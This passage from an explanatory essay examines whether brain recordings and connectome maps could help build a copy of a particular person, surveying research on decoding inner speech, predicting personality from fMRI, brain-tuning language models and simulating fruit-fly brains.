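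Some of the progress in decoding heard speech may come from the timing of words rather than from brain activity. Many decoders receive a stretch of recording for each word, starting when the word begins. If neighbouring stretches overlap, a decoder can infer how long each word lasted, which helps to distinguish "a" from "hospital". *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) found that decoding the words of a sentence together instead of separately raised accuracy from 9.5% to 22.3%, but that replacing the brain recordings with artificial signals unrelated to the brain gave almost the same improvement. The survey also notes that some tests reuse sentences from the training data, so a decoder may recognise a sentence without being able to read a new one.

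Imagined words are even harder to decode. *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping* (2026) claims only that its decoder identified them from MEG more often than chance.

### Inner speech

Implants do much better. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, two people, each with six implanted arrays, typed by attempting finger movements and reached 22 words a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%. Like Brain2Qwerty, this system reads attempts to move. Kunz and colleagues investigated whether implants could also pick up *inner speech*, the words people say silently to themselves.

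The researchers started with seven short words, so random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. For one participant, a simple program identified the word 97.9% of the time when she tried to say it aloud and 72.6% of the time when she only imagined saying it. Inner speech produced much the same pattern of brain activity as attempted speech, but weaker. The researchers suggest that this weaker activity may not be enough to trigger the movements of speech.

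The participants then silently spoke whole sentences shown on a screen. The researchers trained each decoder on up to an hour of inner speech and on earlier recordings of attempted speech. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rates for three participants were 14%, 24% and 33%. With 125,000 words, enough for ordinary conversation, the error rates ranged from 26% to 54% for the two participants who tried it.

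The most useful thoughts for making a copy of Ruth would be those nobody asked her to have. The researchers tested for such thoughts indirectly. In one test, participants counted shapes of one colour on a screen, and the decoder picked up numbers that tended to rise as they counted. In another, participants were asked to think about a favourite film quotation or to clear their minds. The decoder produced more words for the quotation, but its output was mostly gibberish with a few plausible phrases. The researchers did not publish these phrases because they could not tell whether the words reflected what anyone had been thinking. They say nobody has yet decoded complete, intelligible sentences from free thought.

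Even fluent output would be hard to verify, because a language model can always turn a poor signal into a sensible sentence, and only the participant knows what he or she was thinking. If a decoder reported that Ruth was thinking about a stolen purse, the engineer would have to ask her whether it was right, and she might not admit it because she has kept that secret for more than thirty years.

Implants could, however, reveal a little more than their users intend. Kunz and colleagues found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also decode inner speech with above-chance accuracy. They tried training the decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked on recorded data. They also tried having the decoder ignore everything until the user silently said a keyword. In tests with one participant, the system was right 98.75% of the time about whether she had said it. Both remedies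 protect users only if whoever controls the software chooses to use them.

### Why a decoded word is not a belief

Suppose a decoder finds the sentence "they should ban cigarettes" in Ruth's motor cortex, the region that controls movement, including speech. She might believe it, or she might be remembering something her sister said, rehearsing an argument she disagrees with, or reading a poster on the ward. Kunz and colleagues found that hearing a word or reading it silently produced activity very similar to that of saying it inwardly. For one participant, their program identified 92.1% of the words she heard, compared with 80.0% of the words she tried to say.

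The recordings did contain a strong signal that distinguished trying to speak from imagining speech. An engineer can use it to tell whether Ruth intends to say something aloud, but not whether she is sincere, because saying a sentence takes the same movements of the tongue and lips whether she is lying or telling the truth.

Another of their experiments shows that an electrode in this region can miss a sequence someone is remembering if she has not put it into words. A participant saw three arrows, such as up, right, up, remembered them for a short time and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could decode the directions from the area linked to speech while she was remembering them, probably because she was silently repeating the words. They then showed her the same kind of sequence as a drawing made of three lines, which she had to remember and reproduce with the same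 hand, and they could not decode the directions. When they showed her arrows again and told her to remember them either as words or as a picture, the signal was stronger for words.

Many of Ruth's values are not in her mind at any given time. She would vote for a tobacco ban even if she hadn't thought about tobacco all week. A recording captures what her brain is doing at the time, but a value is largely a matter of what her brain would do if the question came up. The engineer could raise the question while recording, but she would then tell him the answer and he wouldn't need the recording.

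A decoder also has to learn from examples. Researchers can train one to recognise "hospital" because they know when the participant heard or tried to say it. To train one to recognise what Ruth values, they would need examples they already knew were correct. If they used her statements, the decoder would learn to predict her statements, including the mistaken ones. If they used her choices, they would have to decide whether the cigarettes count as something she wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that researchers can't settle that kind of question from behaviour alone.

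Scans can still show something about what a person wants. In 2007 Hilke Plassmann, John O'Doherty and Antonio Rangel scanned hungry people as they bid for snacks, and found that activity in a region behind the forehead rose with the amount each person would pay. A similar scan of Ruth on a Friday might show how strongly she was drawn to a packet of cigarettes. That could help an engineer distinguish a real craving from a habit she no longer enjoys. But she could crave the cigarettes and still wish that she didn't, and the scan would not show which of these two desires she endorses.

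### Predicting personality from a scan

An engineer could also use a scan to estimate Ruth's lasting traits without decoding any of her thoughts. In the most common method, a person lies in an fMRI scanner without doing a task. Software divides the brain into regions and measures how closely activity in each pair of regions rises and falls together, which researchers call *resting-state connectivity*. Marek and colleagues used 394 regions, which make 77,421 pairs. If people with some trait tend to have stronger connections between certain regions, a program could learn to predict the trait from those connections.

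For years, small studies reported many links of this kind. Marek and colleagues tested how reliable these results were, using three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. They compared brain measurements with scores for thinking ability and mental health, but did not study personality itself. In the main dataset, of children aged nine and ten, the typical correlation between one brain measurement and one score was 0.01. Only 1% of the correlations were above 0.06, and the largest that was replicated in a second group of children was 0.16.

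The typical brain-scanning study has about 25 participants. Marek and colleagues calculate that with so few people, a correlation can be off by up to 0.52 in either direction by chance. If the true figure is 0.06, one laboratory might find 0.5 and another −0.4. The laboratory that finds 0.5 is more likely to publish, so published results exaggerate the link. When Marek and colleagues ran the same analysis on two separate groups of fewer than 500 people, a significant result in one group appeared in the other only about 5% of the time. Even with nearly 2,000 people in each group, the rate was 25%.

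Programs that combine many brain measurements do better. The best correlation Marek and colleagues found this way was 0.39, for a test of acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. A correlation of that size accounts for 15% of the variation in people's scores, and would correctly identify the higher scorer of two children about 63% of the time.

Predictions of personality itself are weaker. Julien Dubois and colleagues (2018) used an hour of resting-state scans from each of 884 young adults to predict their scores on the five personality traits psychologists most often measure. Only openness to experience, which includes curiosity and interest in the arts, was reliably predictable, with a correlation of 0.24. The predictions of extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness could have been due to chance. The program that Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell tested in 2015 reached a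 correlation of 0.56 using only Facebook likes.

In 2026, *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* reported a failed attempt to reproduce earlier links between personality and resting-state connectivity. The researchers concluded that studies testing so many possible links at once need much stricter statistics. They did not claim that personality is unconnected to the organisation of the brain.

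In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) argue that programs that combine many measurements can give repeatable results with far fewer people than the thousands Marek and colleagues recommended. In *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) recommend choosing participants who differ widely on the trait being studied and scanning the same people more than once. Leon Ooi, Thomas Yeo and colleagues (2025) found that longer scans improve predictions, and that about 30 minutes per person usually gives the best value for money.

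The data from Marek and colleagues support the case for longer scans in one respect. When someone had a second scan, the connectivity measurements correlated with those from the first at 0.39 in the dataset with six-minute scans, 0.48 in the one with twenty-minute scans and 0.79 in the one with an hour per person. An unreliable measurement hides part of any real connection. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together. The test scores had a reliability of 0.90, so for the largest single correlation in the children's data this gives

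0.16 ÷ √(0.48 × 0.90) ≈ 0.24

Better measurement helps, but the correlations remain weak. When Marek and colleagues took 900 people from each dataset, the strongest 1% of correlations began at 0.12 with hour-long scans and at 0.09 with six-minute scans.

Most of this dispute is about how many people researchers need to scan to find a link that other laboratories can confirm. For someone copying Ruth, the strength of the link matters more. A correlation of 0.24 that appears in every study is a solid scientific result, but it accounts for less than 6% of the variation between people. These personality studies all use scans to predict answers to a questionnaire. Ruth could fill one in herself in ten minutes, while Marek and colleagues put the cost of an hour in the scanner at about $1,000.

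A scanner may be better suited to comparing Ruth with herself at different times than to predicting how she differs from other people. Marek and colleagues note that repeated scans of one person can produce a precise map of that individual's brain, and that studies comparing people with themselves over time often find larger effects. An engineer with a hundred hours of recordings of Ruth's brain could compare the times she said yes to a request with the times she said no. He would not need scans of thousands of other people, but Ruth would have to make a great many decisions inside the scanner.

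## Training a model on brain recordings as well as behaviour

An engineer who can't decode Ruth's thoughts could still use recordings of her brain to train a copy. He would train it to predict two things at once: what she says or does, and what a scanner or headset records while she does it. Training would then try to reduce

total error = behaviour error + λ × recording error

where λ (lambda) sets how much the recordings count. If λ is zero, this is ordinary training on behaviour. The engineer never has to work out what a signal means, because the copy only has to predict it.

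Brain recordings could help an engineer choose between explanations that fit Ruth's behaviour equally well. Suppose one version of the copy predicts that she will refuse Saturday shifts because her back hurts, and another because she dislikes the ward manager, and her messages fit both equally well. If each recording of her hearing a request is 1.2 times as likely under the first version, then ten independent recordings together are 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as likely under it. An engineer who began with no preference can now be about 86% sure that her back is the reason, and can predict that she would accept a desk job on a Saturday.

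This works only if the two versions predict different recordings. To make those predictions, a language model must first learn from other data how a person's brain responds to pain and to resentment, because it has no body or brain of its own.

### Learning from a teacher's internal states

Engineers already do something similar with artificial networks. They train a small network (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher), so that they have a model that needs less computing power. This is called *distillation*. *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems*, an online post ("ems" are emulated people), points out that the student can learn not only from the teacher's final answers but also from which parts of the input the teacher attends to, the activity inside the teacher, and the probability the teacher gives each possible answer. If a teacher gives 60% to refusing a shift, 30%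 to asking for double pay and 10% to accepting, the student learns all three figures, whereas Ruth's behaviour shows only the option she chose.

The post proposes training a model with a person as the teacher, using brain implants to observe some of the person's brain activity. It describes the resulting models as "basically copies" if they behave like the people they learned from.

A brain is a much less useful teacher than an artificial neural network. Some speech models used in the experiments below have twelve layers, each holding 768 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound. An engineer can read all 9,216 numbers exactly and calculate how changing any one would alter the output. Each number in an fMRI image averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons over several seconds, and researchers can't rerun Ruth's brain with one neuron changed to see how her behaviour would differ.

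The post therefore suggests a test without surgery, which involves blurring the teacher's internal states, adding noise, and checking whether the student still learns from them. The best teachers would be two networks that give the same answers during training but different ones in new situations. If the blurred states don't help a student predict which answers its teacher will give in new situations, equally blurred recordings of Ruth probably won't help either.

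### An average brain or a particular one

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern described the general approach in a 2018 essay, *WBE and DRL*, and credited the idea to an online commentator called starspawn0. Gwern called it *brain imitation learning* and placed it between training a network from scratch and emulating a whole brain. In one of his simpler examples, a network learns where drivers look, so it doesn't have to discover which parts of a road matter. In another, an image classifier is penalised for treating two pictures as similar when human brains respond to them differently.

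Gwern first wrote that such methods "merely seek to imitate an average brain" rather than copy a particular person. He then refined the goal to finding the general method of thinking that each brain carries out in its own way. He also doubted that brain data would give the best results on any task at the time, because adding more ordinary data would usually work better.

Gwern's later proposal, *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, does aim at individuals. It divides the brain into regions and trains a separate network, or module, for each one on whatever detailed data exist. Together, the modules must also reproduce overall measurements of a person, such as EEG or fMRI recordings or even an IQ score. An engineer would first train the system on many people, then adapt it to one person by scanning the regions that most distinguish that person, as far as the budget allowed. Gwern reasons that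 human brains are so similar that a few million letters of DNA and a few megabytes of personal history might account for the differences.

The hard part is inferring connections from the overall signal they produce, because very different sets of connections could produce the same EEG. Gwern admits to "furiously handwaving" at this step. His proposal also needs detailed scans of brain tissue, whereas the methods in this section need only recordings from a living person.

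### Half an hour with an interface

niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, collects arguments for and against using such recordings to make AI systems safer. One hope is that they would help machines to learn what people value, or to imitate them. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has asked how much meaningful data half an hour with a brain-computer interface would provide, compared with half an hour of typing.

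A MEG helmet with 306 sensors, each taking 1,000 16-bit readings a second, would produce about 1.1 gigabytes of data in half an hour, but most of that would be noise or repetition. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault et al., 2024) makes a more useful comparison by collecting the rates at which people had sent information through various interfaces. The best implant for decoding speech reached 13.33 bits a second, fMRI text decoding 6.95 and free spelling with EEG 1.31. One EEG method reached 16.86, but its users choose letters by looking at flickering targets, so it is closer to a keyboard than to a record of thinking. Mineault and colleagues warn that the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison.

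The engineer wants to know what an EEG cap would add while Ruth types, and these rates also measure something slightly different. When she spells out a sentence through the cap, he gets only the sentence, which she could have typed.

Suppose she composes answers at 40 words a minute, with five characters a word and one bit a character. In half an hour she types 6,000 bits. Suppose also that she has a favourable or unfavourable reaction every five seconds, each equally likely, and that the cap identifies it correctly 80% of the time. Each reaction then supplies 1 − H(0.8) bits, where H(0.8), the uncertainty left by a signal that is right 80% of the time, is 0.72:

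360 reactions × 0.28 bits ≈ 100 bits

At best, an implant would perfectly decode every word she thinks but doesn't type. If she thinks at 160 words a minute and types at 40, that adds 120 words a minute.

| Source of data | Bits in half an hour |
|---|---|
| Typed answers | 6,000 |
| Extra from an EEG cap that detects reactions | 100 |
| Extra from an implant that decodes all unspoken words | 18,000 |

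On these assumptions, a cap adds less than 2% to what Ruth types, while an ideal implant would quadruple the total. No existing implant comes close to the ideal, since decoders have produced mostly gibberish from free thought. The estimate for the cap could be several times too low if the cap also picked up other things, such as attention or surprise. It could also be too high, since her typed answers would already suggest many of her reactions.

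If Ruth were willing to report her reactions, she could supply 360 bits by pressing one of two keys each time. The cap is more useful for reactions she can't or won't report. A hundred bits about why she refuses shifts could also be more useful than thousands about hospital parking.

*Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* similarly concludes that EEG caps are probably too little for their cost, and suggests spending the money on more people without them. It also says that 100,000 implanted fibres per person is probably too much. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, proposes that the people who rate AI answers during training wear caps, since they are already sitting there and the extra cost would be small. A system could then learn from the raters' brain responses as well as their stated ratings.

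Mineault and colleagues think brain data would be worth collecting when behaviour can't supply the information, or when recordings provide more information for the money than behaviour does. They call the second condition a high bar, because researchers can collect behavioural data cheaply online.

### Experiments with people listening to stories

Researchers have trained models on brain recordings, but to improve models of language or of the brain, not to imitate a particular person. In *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (2019), Dan Schwartz, Mariya Toneva and Leila Wehbe fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on recordings of people reading a chapter of a book. The tuned models predicted fMRI signals better than the original, especially in brain areas that handle language. Training on MEG recordings from eight people before training on fMRI gave mixed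 results.

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva tried the method on three speech models, with better controls, in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024). Eight people had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. The researchers trained each model to predict a listener's scans from the sound, then tested it on a story left out of training. They scored its predictions relative to how consistently the listener's brain responded when the same story was repeated, much as others divide a copy's accuracy by the target's consistency.

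For two of the three models, the score in the brain's language areas rose by about 30%. The third, Whisper, didn't improve significantly. To check that the recordings caused the gains, the researchers trained some versions on scans matched to the wrong parts of the stories and others on the internal states of a larger speech model. Both predicted brain activity less well than the untuned models. Tuning on the correct scans also improved most of the language skills they tested, such as recognising speech, but didn't consistently improve emotion recognition.

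Another control makes the gain in language skills less remarkable. The researchers trained speech models on the internal states of text models, without any brain data, and this helped with the same two tasks on which brain recordings had helped most. Moussa and Toneva (2025) later found, in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, that with enough recordings the brain-tuned model only equalled one tuned on a text model. The speech models seem to have learned something about meaning from the scans that they could have learned from text instead.

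The only one of these experiments about anything resembling a person's values, a study of moral judgement, had less encouraging results. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, used fMRI scans of people rating how wrong various actions were. They fine-tuned several small language models on the scans, on a set of moral questions, or on both. Adding the scans didn't consistently improve the models' answers, and the models didn't become significantly better at predicting new scans. For one version of BERT, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity was 0.217 before training and 0.213 after. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data.

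### Whether the gain belongs to one person

A 30% improvement could come from learning how one listener's brain works or how people's brains work in general. The 2024 study trained a separate model for each person, but only because the number of measurements differed from brain to brain, and it reported the average result. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) did the same. To establish that the gain is specific to each person, researchers would also have to test each model on other people.

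Moussa and Toneva made that comparison in a 2025 study. They aligned the brains to a common map and trained one model on about 16 hours of recordings from each of three listeners. It predicted brain responses up to 50% better than the untuned model. It also did better than models trained on one person, even at predicting the responses of those three listeners. For new people, it needed only a fifth as much data as the untuned model to reach the same score.

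The shared model had three times as many recordings to learn from. The comparison suggests that, with 16 hours per person, adding recordings from two other people helps more than specialising in one, but it doesn't prove that personal differences are useless. In all these tests the researchers also fitted a simple formula for each person, linking the model's internal states to that person's brain activity, and this formula could capture personal differences that the tuned model had not learned.

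The benefit can carry over to another recording method. In *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026), researchers tuned a speech model on fMRI from three people, which improved its predictions of recordings from electrodes on the surface of other people's brains. Because the improvement carried over to different people and equipment, it probably has little to do with what is particular to those three individuals.

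Brain responses differ from person to person, and some models can learn these differences. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) describes TRIBE v2, which predicts brain responses to films and speech. Fine-tuning it on at most an hour of one person's recordings significantly improved its predictions for that person. The model still predicted a group's average response better than any individual's, partly because averaging removes noise as well as personal differences.

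*RABBiT* (2026) splits each person's brain response into a part shared with other people and a personal part. It also compares each person's response with the group average, first with that person included in the average and then without. Leaving the person out made little difference in areas that process the sound of speech, but made the match much worse in higher language areas. Those areas may differ more between people, which would help someone copying Ruth. They may also be noisier, which could worsen the match in the same way, because an average that includes a person also includes their noise.

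The strongest claim about individuals comes from *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space* (Subramanian, Bettadapura and Sathish, 2026), a paper from the company Kubo Technologies. The study used EEG recordings from 30 people reading sentences, and fitted formulas to predict the strength of a reader's brainwaves from a language model's internal state for each word. For the fastest brainwaves, the predictions of formulas fitted to one person had an average correlation of 0.183 with the real signal, compared with 0.020 for a formula fitted to everyone together. Scrambling which word went with which recording reduced the correlation to almost zero.

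This ninefold advantage fell to threefold (0.169 against 0.057) when the researchers removed the effects of simple properties such as word length and frequency. A correlation of 0.183 also accounts for only 3% of the variation in the signal. To show that the formulas didn't transfer between people, the researchers reported correlations of 0.369 for the right person and 0.143 for others, but these correlations were for pupil size, not EEG. The 0.369 may also be inflated, since the same measure gave only 0.261 on sentences held back from training.

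Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their EEG measurements depend partly on how readers move their eyes, so a personal pattern could reflect reading habits. They suggest using the patterns to make a language model respond differently to each headset wearer, but haven't tried it. They showed that a model's internal states can help predict one reader's brain signals, which is much less than making the model write or choose like that reader.

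### A signal that is either predictable or noisy

All these experiments train a model to predict brain recordings from the words a person heard or read. This is a problem for copying someone, because if the model can already predict Ruth's brain activity from those words, the recording adds no new information about her. The activity it can't predict might be specific to her, but it might also be noise. The recordings' value for copying her depends on how much person-specific information they add to her words.

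A predictable signal can still help during training, before the model has learned to predict it, by steering it towards one way of processing words over another. But the steering may not be precise enough. Mineault and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain activity of people who spoke only English and so were presumably not translating German. If brain recordings can't distinguish such different tasks, they may not distinguish Ruth's bad back from her dislike of her manager.

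Longer recordings would reduce the noise. Mineault and colleagues recommend at least ten hours per person, and ideally hundreds, rather than short sessions with many people. One project they describe scanned people while they watched about 50 hours of the television comedy *Friends*. Training a general model on many brains first, as Moussa and Toneva did, would reduce how much recording Ruth had to provide. Both remedies have limits for her purposes, because recordings of someone watching television would capture few decisions like the ones she makes about weekend shifts.

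A decoder for approval or regret that learns from Ruth's reports will also learn any mistakes in them. Predicting raw recordings avoids this, because the recording is the correct answer. Researchers can also label recordings using events. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) uses an EEG response that occurs when people notice an error, and treats it as a penalty for a robot they are watching. But its decoder learned from several people's recordings together, so it relies on a response they share. It is also much easier to agree that a robot has made an error than that Ruth made one by buying cigarettes.

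niplav's main objection is that interfaces only speed up communication. If one makes a supervisor twice as effective, an AI that becomes twice as capable cancels the advantage. This matters less for copying, because Ruth doesn't become harder to copy while the engineer works. niplav's point about opportunity cost does apply, since the engineer could spend the same money and hours of Ruth's time on interviews.

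A direct test would compare five copies of Ruth, all trained on the same choices. The first would have only the choices, and the second would also have recordings made while she chose. The third would have her recordings matched to the wrong questions, and the fourth would have another nurse's recordings for the same questions. The fifth would have no recordings, but would have extra interviews that took as much of Ruth's time as the scanning. The recordings have added something specific to Ruth only if the second copy predicts her new choices better than the first, third and fourth. To justify the scanning, it would also have to predict them better than the fifth.

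The engineer would need many new choices from Ruth to detect a small benefit. Suppose the first copy is right 70% of the time and the second 73%, and that exactly one of them is right on one question in ten. Ruth would have to answer about 870 new questions for the engineer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

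## Emulating a brain from its structure

Instruments that record a living brain have to work fast and do little harm. An engineer who waited until Ruth died could spend years studying her brain. He would preserve its structure with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Then he would trace every neuron from slice to slice to produce a *connectome*, a map of her neurons and their connections, and run a computer model of it.

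Scanning destroys the brain, so he would have only one attempt. But if the emulation worked, it would remember even the purse.

### From a map to a working model

A scan shows which neurons connect and how many synapses join them. The engineer also has to work out how each neuron responds to its inputs, which is hard to see in dead tissue. Philip Shiu and colleagues got around this in a 2024 model of the fruit fly's brain by giving every neuron the same simple rule. A neuron's voltage v follows

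τ × dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

where v₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts and g is the input from other neurons. The constant τ, 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. If v rises above −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike and starts again from rest. When a neuron receives a spike, g changes by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse in that connection, up if the sender excites and down if it inhibits. The change then fades over several milliseconds. With these settings, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver a spike at the same moment.

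The number of synapses is the only one of these quantities that comes straight from the map. A program predicts from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. Shiu and colleagues took most of the other values from earlier models and recordings. They chose the value 0.275 themselves, so that the taste of sugar would activate a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

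Synapses differ in strength, and neurons differ in how they respond. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) notes that a table of connections lacks the exact strength of each synapse, the delay before its signal arrives and the electrical properties of each neuron. Neurons also influence one another without synapses, by releasing chemicals that drift to cells further away. In one experiment, researchers stimulated neurons in worms' heads and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict.

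Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, looked for the effects of such gaps by running a fly connectome with Shiu's settings. In a real fly, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers a jump away from approaching objects. In the model, it fired but couldn't activate the next neuron in the pathway. The map contains only chemical synapses, but real flies also have an electrical junction between these two cells. The pathway worked once the researchers added the junction by hand.

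The model's sense of smell was wrong too. Any odour activated 68% of the cells used to learn smells, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly, mainly because the model made one class of connections much too strong. This also spoiled its learning. The map contains no rule for how experience changes a synapse, so the researchers wrote one that weakened certain synapses when the fly received a punishment signal. The simulated fly learned to avoid an odour even if the odour had been absent during the punishment. It learned to associate an odour with punishment only after the researchers cut those connections to 15% of their original strength.

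An emulation of Ruth could go wrong in the same way. Without a learning rule, it would forget each conversation as soon as the conversation ended. If the rule were slightly wrong, the emulation might start out like Ruth and become less like her every day.

### What researchers have mapped and recorded

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. It compares progress on five animals, and the table adds mouse and human neuron counts from Schons's Asimov Press essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*.

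| Animal | Neurons | Mapped in enough detail to show synapses | Recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten animals | About half the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Over 70,000 neurons, about once a second |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brains of both sexes | Single neurons in the upper third of the brain |
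| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Small patches, in patients |

The human sample contains about 16,000 neurons, and people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of them. No method has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm.

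Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a lack of data limits emulation more than computing power does, although computer memory would also be a problem for a mouse brain. They describe a model, trained on recordings of 284 worms, that could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. To predict nine times as far ahead, it would need recordings from about 8,400 worms. Another model was trained on a two-hour recording of one zebrafish, and adding recordings from two other fish did not improve it.

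Researchers also rarely have a map and a recording of the same animal's brain. Without both, it is hard to learn how a neuron's appearance relates to its behaviour. One group is trying to get both by mapping the brain of the zebrafish it recorded for two hours.

The two kinds of data will probably not improve at the same rate. Researchers can take as long as they need to image preserved tissue, but recording every neuron in a living mammal may remain impractical for the foreseeable future. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest learning the relationship between structure and behaviour in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then using it to infer how neurons behave in larger brains. An emulation of Ruth would depend on this approach working, because nobody could record all her neurons while she was alive. It would also require human neurons to follow rules that researchers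 could learn from other animals.

### The price of a mouse

Computers now do most of the tracing, but people have to correct their mistakes. Correcting the first complete map of an adult fly's brain took 33 person-years. At the same pace per neuron, correcting a map of a human brain would take about 20 million person-years.

The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that these corrections would account for nearly all of the cost of mapping a mouse brain. Schons quotes its figures as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for corrections. Twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years, and the whole project would take up to 17 years.

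Schons now thinks that mapping a mouse brain would take about five years and cost $100 million. He bases this on three recent advances. Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue up to twenty times with a swelling gel, so that ordinary light microscopes can show its connections. Protein "barcodes" give each neuron its own colour, making it easier to follow. A Google program called PATHFINDER traces neurons with fewer mistakes, so people have less to correct.

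| Estimate for a mouse | Total cost | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust, 2023 | $7.2–21.3 billion | $103–304 |
| Schons | $100 million | $1.43 |

The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish maps. But nobody has yet used these three methods together on a whole mouse brain, and $1.43 is a forecast. At that price, a human map would cost about $120 billion. The barcodes would be a particular problem for Ruth because living neurons have to make the proteins, so she would need some form of gene therapy throughout her brain before she died.

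### Virtual flies

Shiu and colleagues' model is the best evidence so far that a map can predict behaviour. It contains over 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The researchers activated its taste neurons, or the neurons that detect movement of the antennae, and recorded which other neurons responded. They compared the results with recordings from real flies and with how flies behaved when researchers switched particular neurons on or off. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that 91% of 164 predictions were right.

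Those predictions concerned feeding and grooming, which flies perform in much the same way every time. The model has no body and doesn't learn, and its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them.

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu also works, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

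Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more modest result. The team connected Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts what the body touches or tastes into activity in the model's sensory neurons. It then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. One pair of cell types controls turning, another type controls forward speed, and a motor neuron triggers feeding. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into leg movements.

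The brain model therefore issues the command to walk but doesn't calculate how to move the six legs. The team set by hand how strongly each command affects the body. The team also calls the fly's vision "decorative", because what the fly sees hardly affects what it does. The model largely leaves out learning, hormones and states such as hunger. The company says its results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

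Many more virtual flies appeared in September 2026, after the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia released a map of a male fly's nervous system. The map has about 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord, which does the job of a spinal cord, so a programmer can follow a signal from one animal's senses to its muscles. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates and colleagues (2026) report that about 1,300 neurons carry signals from a fly's brain to its cord. A model that reads only a few of them ignores most of what the brain sends.

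People soon posted videos of fly brains playing computer games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault looked at the source code where he could find it, and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The maker of a fly that played *Beat Saber*, a game about hitting blocks in time to music, said it had overlearned one track, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers had attached a flexible trained network to the connectome or changed the strengths of the connections through training. Mineault objects that a network trained this way can learn the task itself, so its success shows little about the fly's wiring.

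### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem in *The digital sphinx* with a deliberately absurd model. They used the connectome of a worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to control the body of a virtual fly.

The researchers kept the worm's network fixed and attached an ordinary artificial neural network that converted the activity of the worm's neurons into movements of the fly's legs. They trained this added network by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out small changes and keeps those that raise its score. Here the score depended on how closely the virtual legs followed the recorded movements of real flies. After training, the fly walked realistically.

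The simulated fly had a brain modelled on a worm's, but it moved like a real fly because the researchers had trained it to reproduce a fly's movements. Its lifelike movements were therefore no evidence that it worked as a fly does. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Brunton's advice to be "really careful in interpreting this kind of work".

The paper's reviewers at the journal *eLife* agreed with the warning but wanted stronger evidence. Brunton and colleagues had suggested that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, but they hadn't tried one. Two reviewers also pointed out that walking might be an unusually easy case. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the added network may have used a rhythm in the worm's neurons to move the legs. Navigating by sight might have been harder for the sphinx to learn.

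One reviewer asked how the researchers could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't known from the start. An experiment by Minnick and colleagues suggests an answer. They put their untrained fly connectome in a virtual body and released it in nine arenas containing 32 odour sources. They then shuffled the wiring so that each neuron had the same number of connections but connected to different neurons. The original network reached 95% of the sources and the shuffled one reached 18%, while a fly wandering at random would have reached about 7%.

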